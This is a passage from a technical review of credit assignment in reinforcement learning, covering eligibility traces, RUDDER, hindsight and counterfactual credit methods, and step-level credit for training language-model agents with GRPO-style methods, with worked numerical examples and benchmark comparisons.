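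The 100-step task shows how much credit for early actions depends on the critic. The table assumes that the first choice adds 0.5 to the last reward. An accurate critic includes this effect in its value estimate immediately after the choice. A critic that leaves it out gives the same value after either choice, even if all its other estimates are correct.

| λ | Variance of the advantage estimate | Rollouts per alternative, accurate critic | Share of the effect that reaches the first choice if the critic misses it |
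| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 168 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 44 | about 1,400 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 3,200 | 100% |

A low λ saves a lot of data when the critic is accurate. If the critic misses an early action's effect on a late reward, an agent with a λ of 0 would never detect that effect, and one with a λ of 0.99 would need about 10,000 rollouts, three times as many as with Monte Carlo returns. The critic can eventually learn the effect, but only if its input state records which action the agent took. Otherwise, more training won't help, and a high λ is safer.

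### A recency rule, and a defence of it

Eligibility traces give more credit to recent actions whether or not those actions mattered. With a λ of 0.9 and no discounting, an action ten steps before the reward gets 35% of the credit of the last action, and one 100 steps before gets 0.003%. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that this uses closeness in time as a substitute for relevance. However, traces pass back the critic's prediction errors rather than the rewards themselves. If an early event leads the critic to expect the reward, the error occurs at that event, and the credit has fewer steps to travel back.

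*Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) defends the recency heuristic on mathematical grounds. The analysis covers all methods that update an estimate by a weighted sum of later prediction errors, with weights that depend only on the delay. The weak form of the heuristic requires that these weights never increase with delay and never become negative. The paper proves that any method meeting this requirement, with the first weight set to 1, is equivalent to averaging n-step targets with positive weights. Each of those targets brings the estimates closer to the true values on average, so the method can't diverge when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and follows the policy it is evaluating.

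Breaking the rule can have severe effects even on a trivial problem. One counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The agent stays in its current state 40% of the time and otherwise moves to the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. It updates each state using only the surprise from one step later than usual.

Suppose the estimates start at +1 and −1. The surprise on leaving the first state averages −1.18, which shows that +1 is too high, and the surprise on leaving the second averages +1.18. But the delayed rule updates the first state with the surprise from whichever state comes next, which is usually the second. The first state's average update is 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.18 − 0.4 × 1.18) = +0.21, which raises an estimate that was already too high. The second state's estimate falls by the same amount, and the errors keep growing.

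Knowing that a reward always comes exactly 20 steps after its cause therefore doesn't make it safe to shift the trace by 20 steps. But this defence doesn't show that recent actions are more likely to be the cause. Nor does it justify a short memory, because Monte Carlo learning also satisfies the weak heuristic by giving all later surprises the same weight apart from discounting. Daley and colleagues note that some methods that break the rule still converge.

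The long tail of the trace seems to matter more than its smooth decline. In experiments, agents trained on a random walk through 19 states, with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other, using methods matched to have the same expected rate of learning. Weights that fell in stages did as well as smoothly falling ones, and better at large step sizes. Cutting the weights to zero after 10 or 20 steps made the results worse at large step sizes.

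### RUDDER: moving the reward to where the prediction changed

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, took a different approach to late rewards. Their method pays the agent at the moments when the final result became more or less likely. It trains a network with a memory to predict the whole rollout's return from the steps so far, and then replaces the original rewards with

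new reward at a step = prediction after the step − prediction before it

If the network's predictions for a pump order match the critic's estimates above, the single reward of 90 becomes 80 for placing the order, +6 for the delivery, −3 for the installation and 0 for the first month. A final correction of +7 keeps the total at 90.

The changes in RUDDER's predictions look just like one-step surprises, but its predictor learns differently. In one-step learning, the critic trains on its own later estimates, so information about late rewards has to travel back step by step. RUDDER's network trains directly on final returns and can retain information about a decisive early event for the rest of the rollout.

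Because the total reward in every rollout is unchanged, the best policy stays the same however poor the predictions are. The gain in speed, however, depends on their accuracy. If the predictions are perfect, the later redistributed rewards average zero, so the agent can judge an action by the next reward alone and ignore the noise in the others. If they are poor, an agent that ignores later rewards will misjudge actions because of the prediction errors.

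Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, only the first two of 20 moves affect the reward. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end, while any other pair gives +50 immediately. On all three tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

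The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, so the final scores are weak evidence of a general benefit. The improvement was considerable on four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, but each result was an average over only three training runs.

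The researchers list several weaknesses. Training the extra network takes time, so the method may not help when rewards come quickly. The network has difficulty with very long sequences, and in the Atari tests it processed chunks of 500 frames. Its prediction errors can also create false rewards. If the prediction changes when nothing important has happened, the agent gets credit or blame for the change.

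*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods for dividing the return among steps. The simplest gives every step an equal share. Others learn a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return, or estimate that sum from random subsets of steps to save computation. Equal shares can work because a helpful action tends to appear in better rollouts, so its average share rises over time, but a single rollout doesn't show which step mattered.

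*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) redistributes the reward across steps according to how well each one explains the outcome. Like RUDDER, it keeps the total reward unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that the right steps get the credit. *SpikeCredit* (2026) focuses on the network's memory, because a method can't credit an early event if the network has kept no trace of it.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies redistribution to a system that suggests physical activity. Twelve decisions share one weekly outcome. Repeated or badly timed suggestions may also make people see the system as less useful, which affects the following week's outcome. The method divides the credit using a diagram of these assumed causes and measurements made after each suggestion. This could work well with little data, but errors in the diagram would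 assign credit to the wrong decisions.

### Hindsight credit assignment

A predictor of the return can still reward an action for good luck that followed it. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead estimate how relevant an action was to reaching a particular later state. They compare two probabilities:

credit for a later reward = (h ÷ π − 1) × reward

Here π is the probability that the policy takes the action, and h is the probability that the agent took that action, given the later state it reached. Suppose the policy picks left or right with equal probability, and 80% of the rollouts that reach a goal worth 10 began with left. Then h ÷ π is 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so each time the agent reaches the goal, left gets +6 and right gets −6. If only half of those rollouts had begun with left, the ratio would be 1 and left would get no credit, however soon the reward followed.

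This formula gives the correct advantage on average if h is accurate. One rollout can also update the advantage estimates for every action, including those the agent didn't take. A second version conditions h on the return instead of the later state, and multiplies the return by (1 − π ÷ h).

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with standard policy learning on three small problems, averaging 100 runs for each result:

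- In Shortcut, one action at each step leads straight to the goal and another leads along a longer chain. The state version learned to take the shortcut faster.
- In Delayed effect, the first choice determines the final reward, but the states in between look identical and give noisy rewards. Learning from 3-step targets failed because the critic couldn't tell those states apart. Monte Carlo learning worked but suffered from the noise. The state version was the most robust, while the return version did no better than Monte Carlo, because it had to model the noise as well.
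- In Ambiguous bandit, two actions usually lead to different states with overlapping rewards. Both versions beat the standard method. When the researchers hid the state's identity, the state version failed but the return version still helped.

These problems show that each version works where its information is useful, but they are far simpler than most tasks. A 2019 NeurIPS summary of the peer reviews called the idea potentially significant but noted its limited empirical support. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues still listed how to learn h efficiently from limited data as an open question. h also changes whenever the policy does, so the estimate has to keep up. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) adds that early in training, an agent's actions often carry little information about its returns, so there is little to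 learn the ratio from.

### Counterfactual contribution analysis

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identified a more basic flaw in the state version. If a state records what the agent did earlier, that action always looks relevant to reaching the state.

The paper's main test task shows the problem. The agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of varying value, and at the end can use the key to open a door to a treasure. Suppose the agent picks up the key half the time, so π is 0.5. The state shows whether it has the key, so in any later state with a key, h is 1 and h ÷ π is 2. The formula therefore credits picking up the key with the full value of every apple, even though the apples would have been there anyway. These errors cancel out over many rollouts, but they add as much noise as Monte Carlo learning does.

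Meulemans and colleagues' method, COCOA, keeps the formula but calculates h from the reward instead of the whole state:

contribution = (probability of the action given the later reward) ÷ (probability of the action under the policy) − 1

Agents are equally likely to get an apple with or without the key, so the key's contribution to the apple is 1 − 1 = 0. Only agents with the key can get the treasure, so the key's contribution to the treasure is 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = +1.

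When the key and door were 100 steps apart and the methods used exact contributions, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while both hindsight versions did barely better than Monte Carlo learning. When all the methods had to learn their estimates with neural networks, COCOA also needed fewer rollouts than the others. As the distance between key and door increased, the other methods got worse, while COCOA stayed roughly stable.

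The basic version has trouble when different events give the same reward. It did noticeably worse when Meulemans and colleagues set the treasure's value equal to that of one of the apples. A second version, which learns features of the object that gave the reward, continued to perform well. If every state has a unique reward value, the original flaw returns, because the reward then carries as much information about past actions as the state does. Errors in the learned contributions can also bias the policy's updates. The model can learn only from rewards that the current policy obtains, so an agent that never opens the door can't learn what the key is for.

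### Holding luck fixed

COCOA compares probabilities averaged over chance events. A stricter test compares what happened in one rollout with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and the same chance events had occurred. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) approximates this by giving the critic information from later in the rollout, under conditions that keep the updates unbiased. For example, if that information shows that a mild spring helped every supplier's pumps, the critic can raise the baseline used to evaluate the buyer's choice.

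Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, simulate the alternatives. After recording a rollout, their method:

1. picks a random set of steps and draws new actions for them from the policy;
2. simulates the altered rollout, reusing the recorded result wherever the state and action match the original, and drawing new luck elsewhere;
3. subtracts the altered return from the recorded one to get the joint effect of the replaced actions;
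4. divides that effect among the actions.

The division uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members:

credit for an action = average of [effect of replacing the set and this action − effect of replacing the set alone]

The average runs over all sets of other steps and gives each set size equal weight. An action that made no difference gets zero credit on average. Reusing the recorded luck puts the same noise in both returns, so the noise cancels when the method subtracts one from the other.

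One of their tests separates skill from luck. The first of the agent's 100 actions chooses between a skill branch, where its last action decides whether it gets 1 or 0, and a luck branch, where a coin toss decides. Several existing methods did as well as theirs or better when the task had no other noise. After the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, while PPO and a basic Monte Carlo method failed.

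The calculation at the start of this section helps explain the failures. With that much noise, the return has a standard deviation of about 30, and the skill branch is worth only about half a point more even if the agent plays the last step perfectly. Detecting that difference from complete returns would take roughly 30,000 rollouts per branch, but the researchers allowed 3,000 in total.

In another test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row, with a smaller immediate reward available at every step. Li and colleagues gave every method one successful rollout to learn from. The performance of all the existing methods they tested had collapsed by 15 moves. The new method still worked on longer chains, but only with a replay system that favoured the most informative parts of past rollouts, and its performance fell as the chain grew.

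An action's credit also depends on the policy it is compared with, so no single amount is correct. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, almost every step got similar credit when the comparison was with acting at random. When the comparison was with an agent that already knew the way but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

This method needs a simulator that can restart from an altered state. A simulated game allows this, but the workshop can't rerun last winter with a different supplier. Simulation also adds computation. In the skill-and-luck test, each rollout needed one extra simulated rollout, and the method made up for this by learning in at most a quarter as many episodes. In the 25-move test, each rollout needed 16 extra, and the method lost its advantage once the researchers counted all the simulated steps. They ran their training tests only on small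 problems with a limited number of states, so they haven't shown that the benefit carries over to larger tasks.

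## Credit assignment when training language-model agents

Language-model agents usually learn from much coarser credit than the methods above provide. The agent works on a task over many steps, writing text and perhaps calling a tool in each, and receives a single score at the end. The standard training method then gives every step the same credit. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to give each step its own credit without simulating an alternative to each one.

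### One score for the whole rollout

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024. The agent makes several rollouts of the same task, often eight, and each rollout's advantage depends on how its score compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

The group average replaces the critic, so there is no second network to train. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote in a rollout more likely if the rollout scored above the average, and less likely if it scored below.

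Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and one of eight rollouts succeeds. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Every step gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so pointless searches get +2.65 if the agent then guessed correctly, and careful steps get −0.38 if the rollout failed because a website was down.

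Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. In groups of eight attempts, a lone success counts 2.65 times as much as each success in a group with four, compared with 1.75 times without the division. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, tried both versions in a method built on GRPO. Success rates on the harder tasks were higher without the division, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

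Luck does the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its rollouts and the grader misjudges 10% of them at random. Only about 16% of the rollouts that pass are then real successes.

Larger groups help with this, but slowly. A lone success in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 7.9 in a group of 64. But the update averages over the group, so that rollout's weight is 0.12, compared with 0.33 in a group of eight. A larger group also contains more evidence about each action. Suppose half the rollouts start with a plan that succeeds 30% of the time and half with one that succeeds 20% of the time. The worse plan gets more successes than the better one in about 22% of groups of eight, 14% of groups of 64 and 3% of groups of 256.

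Grading each rollout several times reduces grading errors. In the example with the unreliable grader, taking the majority of three gradings raises the share of real successes among the passing rollouts from 16% to 41%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 70%. This only works if the errors are independent. If the grader always passes a certain kind of confident wrong answer, the agent will learn to write such answers no matter how large the group is or how many times each rollout is graded.

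When the luck is in the task rather than the grading, the agent can retry from an intermediate state. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent take a few steps, then samples several continuations from each state it reached. The opening steps get credit based on how the success rate from the state they led to compares with the group's average. Each continuation gets credit based on how its result compares with those of other continuations from the same state. If a lucky rollout passed through a state from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that four new continuations will all fail, indicating that the original success was lucky. The method did well on simulated tasks, but it also starts training near the goal and works backwards along successful examples, so its scores don't show how much the repeated continuations helped.

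Repeating a step also requires an environment that can return to the same state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, warns that feeding the earlier text back into the model may not restore the website, the files or the model's internal state. Zhang recommends running identical copies of a branch to see how much their results differ by chance.

### Why long tasks make it worse

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a way to assign credit. It separates reasoning tasks, in which a model writes one long answer, from agent tasks, in which the model acts and sees the results. A reasoning answer typically runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while an agent's rollout often has 10 to 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens. One bad tool call on the third turn can give dozens of sensible later turns the same penalty.

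Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. One known symptom is that agents start to repeat themselves, because training can't distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which covers 1,547 papers on long tasks, likewise found that a single result at the end generally becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps.

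### Critics on long outputs

Such signals traditionally come from a critic. PPO trains a critic to estimate value after every token, then calculates advantages with the λ-weighted sum of surprises from the previous section. The usual λ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. At that setting, a surprise at the end of an answer has only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its full weight in the advantage 100 tokens earlier. Answers can be much longer than that, and DeepSeek's R1 model writes about 23,000 tokens on average on hard competition problems.

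In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues found that soon after PPO training on such problems began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two faults in the critic.

One problem was the critic's starting point. Engineers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the answer gets longer, and each rise is treated as a better-than-expected result. Early tokens have the most rises ahead of them, so their advantages are too high. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens shortened the answers.

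The other fault was in the critic's training targets. With λ at 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the targets for early tokens, so the critic learns their values from its own estimates for later tokens, which are also wrong.

Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

1. Before the main training, the critic learns from answers written by a fixed policy, with the actual final reward as its target, until its errors are small.
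2. During the main training, the critic uses a λ of 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength. The policy keeps a λ of 0.95, which makes its updates less noisy.

This raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The critic can use a λ of 1 here because there is only one reward and a fixed rule checks the answer. With an unreliable grader, the critic's targets would contain all of the grader's errors, and the critic would need more data to average them out.

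*VAPO* (2025), from the same ByteDance research group, also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (α × length)

If α is 0.05, for example, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. After travelling back 100 tokens, a surprise keeps 13% of its strength in the shorter answer and 82% in the longer one. In both answers, it falls to about 37% after 5% of the text, so the credit given to early tokens still depends on an accurate critic.

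*VAPO* scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME with the model Qwen2.5-32B, more than 10 points above DAPO, a refinement of GRPO without a critic, on the same model. *VAPO* combines the new λ with several other changes, including different limits on policy updates and extra training on correct answers, so λ accounts for only part of the gain. Still, the result shows that critics can work on long outputs if they start out accurate and learn from the real final reward.

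Evidence from tasks with many turns is less clear. In Feng and colleagues' tests on simulated household tasks, ordinary PPO succeeded less often than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% versus 72.8%) but slightly more often with a 7-billion-parameter model (80.4% versus 77.6%).

### Finding the important steps without a critic

Most recent methods for agents keep GRPO's comparison between rollouts and add a second signal for each step. They differ mainly in where that signal comes from. Researchers have tested four of these methods on the same two simulated benchmarks with small Qwen2.5 models. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away, with up to 50 steps each. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.1 million products, where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a description.

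**Repeated states.** Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, uses the fact that rollouts of one task often pass through identical states, such as the same page of search results. It collects all the actions that the agent took from that state and compares what followed:

advantage of a step = A(rollout) + ω × A(step)

A(rollout) is the GRPO advantage, and ω is 1 in their experiments. A(step) is the discounted return after the action minus the average discounted return of all actions from the same state. This difference may also be divided by the standard deviation.

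Suppose the agent visits the same results page three times over two rollouts, with a discount factor of 0.95. In the first rollout, it clicks the wrong item, comes back, then clicks the right item and receives the reward two steps later. The return is 0.81 for the wrong click and 0.90 for the right one. In the second rollout, it goes to the next page and never finds the item, for a return of 0. Without the division, the step advantages are +0.24 for the wrong click, +0.33 for the right click and −0.57 for going to the next page. These rank the actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it, and it gets less than the right click only because of discounting.

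More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld occurred more than once, so the method could make many comparisons. Performance dropped when Feng and colleagues removed either part of the advantage.

**The model's own hindsight.** Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the earlier hindsight method, which compares an action's probability before and after the outcome is known. Their version, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures how likely the model now finds each action it took:

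hindsight ratio = action's probability given the outcome ÷ average of these probabilities over the rollout

advantage of a step = A(rollout) + ω × standardised (hindsight ratio × discounted score)

Each probability is averaged per token, so long actions aren't penalised for their length. The method also limits how large or small the ratio can get.

Unlike the original ratio, this one can reward steps for being predictable. If an action has a 99% probability whether or not the agent knows the outcome, the original ratio is 1 and the action gets no credit. In HCAPO, the same action gets a ratio of 1.32 if the average probability over the rollout is 75%.

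HCAPO also does little about lucky successes. It discards negative hindsight signals in successful rollouts, so a pointless search in the only rollout that succeeded, by luck, still gets its full credit of +2.65. In a failed rollout, the score is zero, which makes the product zero for every step, so hindsight can't identify the good steps.

**A graph of states.** Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get a hindsight signal without asking the model. They show that if each action always leads to the same next state and the task ends in success or failure, the original hindsight ratio equals

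chance of success from the next state ÷ chance of success from the current state

GraphHCA estimates the chance of success from each state by merging all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with a single node for each distinct state. It then works backwards from the successes and failures, giving each state the average value of the states that followed it, reduced slightly for every step. A step's credit is the natural logarithm of the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it, standardised against other steps from the same state. If a step raises the agent's chance of success from 20% to 40%, its credit before standardising is 0.69, even if that rollout later failed.

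When Zhu and colleagues valued each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. A single success can make a poor state look excellent if only the best continuation counts, while the average also includes the failures.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's step and rollout signals but changes their proportions at each step, depending on how surprising the response is under the model's own predictions. Its method, GACA, gives the step signal a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, and the rollout signal the remainder. Here c is the response's surprise divided by the rollout's average. The step signal gets 75% of the weight for a response of average surprise and 100% for one twice as surprising.

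GACA is based on the idea that surprising responses tend to mark real decisions, where the agent might have done something else. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the steps of each rollout, success on ALFWorld fell from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weights. But an unusual action has few other samples to compare with, so GACA may rely most on step credit for the actions where that credit is most affected by chance.

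**Turns that the agent cites.** Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, work on longer search tasks, in which the history outgrows the model's context. The agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and cites the turns that provided important evidence. Citations alone would be easy to abuse, since the agent could cite everything, so the method checks them against other rollouts of the same question:

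advantage of a turn = weight × A(rollout)

- In a successful rollout, a cited turn normally gets a moderate boost. The boost is larger if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a similar turn. It disappears if a failed rollout cites one too.
- In a failed rollout, a cited turn gets an extra penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite a similar turn.
- All other turns keep a weight of 1.

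Requiring two successes gives some protection against luck. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of failures at random, a group of eight failed rollouts has a 57% chance of at least one false pass but only a 19% chance of at least two. But cited turns in a single lucky success still get the moderate boost. Removing the penalties for repeated failures lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points. Removing the rule that cancels the boost when a failed rollout cites a similar turn lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

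### How large the gains are

The table gives each method's gain over GRPO in percentage points, first for the smaller model and then for the larger. The first four methods used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Self-Credit used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which agents search a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions.

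| Method | Source of step credit | Gain over GRPO | Added cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | ALFWorld +13.3, +12.6; WebShop +10.6, +9.1 | 0.15% of training time |
| HCAPO | Model's hindsight | ALFWorld +14.2, +13.8; WebShop +11.7, +7.7 | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | Graph of states | ALFWorld +24.6, +23.5; WebShop +17.2, +7.0 | 0.06% of training time |
| GACA | Rollout and step credit, mixed by surprise | ALFWorld +24.1, +20.6; WebShop +24.2, +17.5 | 0.02% of training time |
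| Self-Credit | Cited turns | BrowseComp-Plus +12.9, +13.7 | Rollouts with 3 to 3.5 times as many turns |

(Feng and colleagues put GiGPO's added cost below 0.002%, but their own timings, 0.54 seconds on top of 363, come to 0.15%.)

These figures are good evidence that step credit helps on these tasks, but they don't show which method is best, because their GRPO baselines differ. With the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO scored 66.1% in Feng and colleagues' tests and 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues'. That difference is larger than HCAPO's gain, and the higher GRPO score exceeds HCAPO's 73.8%. The better version of GiGPO also scored higher than HCAPO on WebShop, reaching 75.2% with the larger model. HCAPO's small lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs.

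GACA's gains are probably the most overstated. The paper takes its GRPO scores from Feng and colleagues, trains only one model of each size, and reports the ALFWorld checkpoints that did best in validation. The smaller model trained for 300 updates on ALFWorld. After 150 updates, as many as Zhu and colleagues used, it had reached 92.2%. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which a model trained the same way with rollout credit alone reached 85.9%, so the adaptive mixture added about 11 points instead of 24. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, so adapting the weights added only about 4 points.

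Part of Self-Credit's gain comes from its summaries, which let the agent search for longer. An earlier method with summaries but no step credit beat GRPO by about 4 points. Self-Credit beat that method by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 10.1 with the larger. The test has only 83 questions, so each one is worth 1.2 points.

### Will the gains carry over?

All four methods tested on ALFWorld and WebShop gained less with the larger model. The differences on ALFWorld were small, but GraphHCA's gain on WebShop fell from 17 points to 7. We would expect this if larger models already learn more from plain GRPO. Self-Credit is a partial counterexample, since its gain was about the same at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Even 32 billion is small next to the strongest current models. Several methods now score above 95% on ALFWorld, which leaves little room to measure further progress there.

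The type of task may matter more than the size of the model. Yin and colleagues also trained agents with GiGPO, and on BrowseComp-Plus it beat GRPO by 4.9 points with the larger model but fell 1.6 points behind with the smaller one. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO 34.3%, both with a small Gemma model. Feng and colleagues expected GiGPO to reduce to GRPO when no states repeat, and so to perform no worse. These results suggest that it can perform worse when the states it matches are a poor basis for comparison. Self-Credit, which looks for similar actions instead of identical states, scored 39.2% on GAIA.

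None of the five papers varies outcome noise in its main experiments. ALFWorld and WebShop have sparse rewards, but fixed rules determine the score, so a rollout can succeed through a lucky choice by the agent but not through random grading error. Self-Credit's tests can also add noise through the language model used as a judge and, for the research questions, through live web searches. Yin and colleagues don't measure how much of the variation in scores comes from either source.

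Another problem is that Qwen3-32B grades the answers on BrowseComp-Plus, and one of the agents it grades is a trained version of the same model. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train long-horizon agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. The risk is probably modest here, since the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, but it would be greater on tasks without a reference answer.

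Noise could affect the methods differently. HCAPO would search for an explanation in the agent's actions even when a pass was accidental. GraphHCA's formula assumes that an action always has the same result, so if a tool works only half the time, the agent gets credit for calling it when it works and blame when it doesn't. These errors average out over enough visits to the same state, but eight rollouts may include only two or three such visits.

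Hidden conditions are harder to deal with. Zhang proves that a log of the text, actions and scores may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden server setting determines which of two tools an agent uses, each half the time, and every rollout succeeds. Tool A might work under both settings and tool B only under the setting that selects it, or the reverse. The logs would be identical in either case, so more rollouts of the same kind wouldn't help. To find out which is true, the agent would have to restore the same state and try the other tool.

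Li, Lee and Bareinboim ran a test with noisy rewards on a small problem. A similar test would be easy to set up for language-model agents on ALFWorld. Researchers could flip 10% of the final scores at random during training, evaluate with the true scores, and check whether each method still outperforms GRPO.

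## Learning before the long-run outcome is known

An agent can't assign credit for a result until it knows the result, and some results take months. It can wait for them and keep making uninformed choices in the meantime, or it can learn from early signals that may favour the wrong action. The workshop's buyer places about 13 weekly orders before the first count arrives. It could judge suppliers by how many pumps survive the first month, but it might learn to prefer pumps that work well at first and wear out quickly.

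### How far to trust an early signal

Even a weak early signal is useful if the agent scales its forecast down to match. Measure the signal and the final outcome in standard deviations from their averages. If both follow bell curves and the link between them is a straight line, then

best forecast = correlation × signal

standard deviation of the remaining error = √(1 − correlation²)

Suppose the correlation between early signals and final counts is 0.5, and final counts average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. If a supplier's early signal is two standard deviations above average, the best forecast of its final count is only one standard deviation above average, or 80, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 8.7. A forecaster who expected the final count to be as far above average as the early signal would predict 90, but the chance of a count that high is only about 12%.

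Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. At a correlation of 0.5, taking every signal at face value gives the same mean squared error as ignoring the signals, and shrinkage cuts that error by a quarter. At lower correlations, taking signals at face value is worse than ignoring them.

A low correlation can have two causes. If the signal is noisy because it comes from only a few pumps, testing more pumps will help. But if first-month survival measures something different from long-run survival, a larger sample won't fix it, and the agent has to wait for later results.

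### Waiting for the real outcome

Waiting for the long-run outcome avoids the risk of a misleading early signal, but it works well only if the options stay available and their values don't change much in the meantime. Researchers study how much waiting hurts performance in bandit problems with delayed feedback. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds a fixed amount to regret when each option's average reward stays the same, but multiplies regret when rewards can change arbitrarily.

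For unchanging averages, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, prove a limit in which the extra regret is roughly

largest number of missing results × average gap between the best option and all options

If two suppliers differ by 5 pumps, the average gap is 2.5, because the better supplier's gap is zero. With 13 results missing, the buyer loses about 33 pumps to the delay, the same as if it split its first 13 orders evenly between the suppliers. This loss occurs only once, however long the buyer keeps ordering.

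When rewards can change arbitrarily, a late result may describe conditions that have since changed. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm and use each copy again only after its previous result has arrived. With a 13-week delay, the buyer needs 14 copies, each learning from a fourteenth of the data. If the ordinary algorithm's regret limit grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the delay makes that limit √14, or about 3.7, times as large.

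Gradual drift falls between these cases. In the earlier example with a drift variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the best running average had an error variance of 0.095. If every result arrives 13 rounds late, the true value has had 13 more rounds to move, and the error variance rises to 0.225.

The initial wait also recurs with every new option. If each supplier stayed in business for only three months, the buyer would never see a final count in time to use it.

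### Replacing the outcome with a prediction

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that arrives later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction:

1. In historical data that include the final outcome, fit a model that predicts it from the early measurements.
2. Run a new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
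3. Predict each participant's final outcome with the model.
4. Compare the average predictions for people who received the new treatment and people who did not.

For an agent, the treatment is an action or a new policy. The comparison gives the true long-run effect under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the people who received the treatment don't differ in some other way that affects the results, after allowing for their recorded characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
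- *Surrogacy*: once we know someone's early measurements and characteristics, knowing whether they received the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of their final outcome.
- *Comparability*: the same early measurements and characteristics predict the same outcome in the historical data and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results, fitted the index on data from three other places, and tried to predict the effect from the first few quarters of results.

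| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

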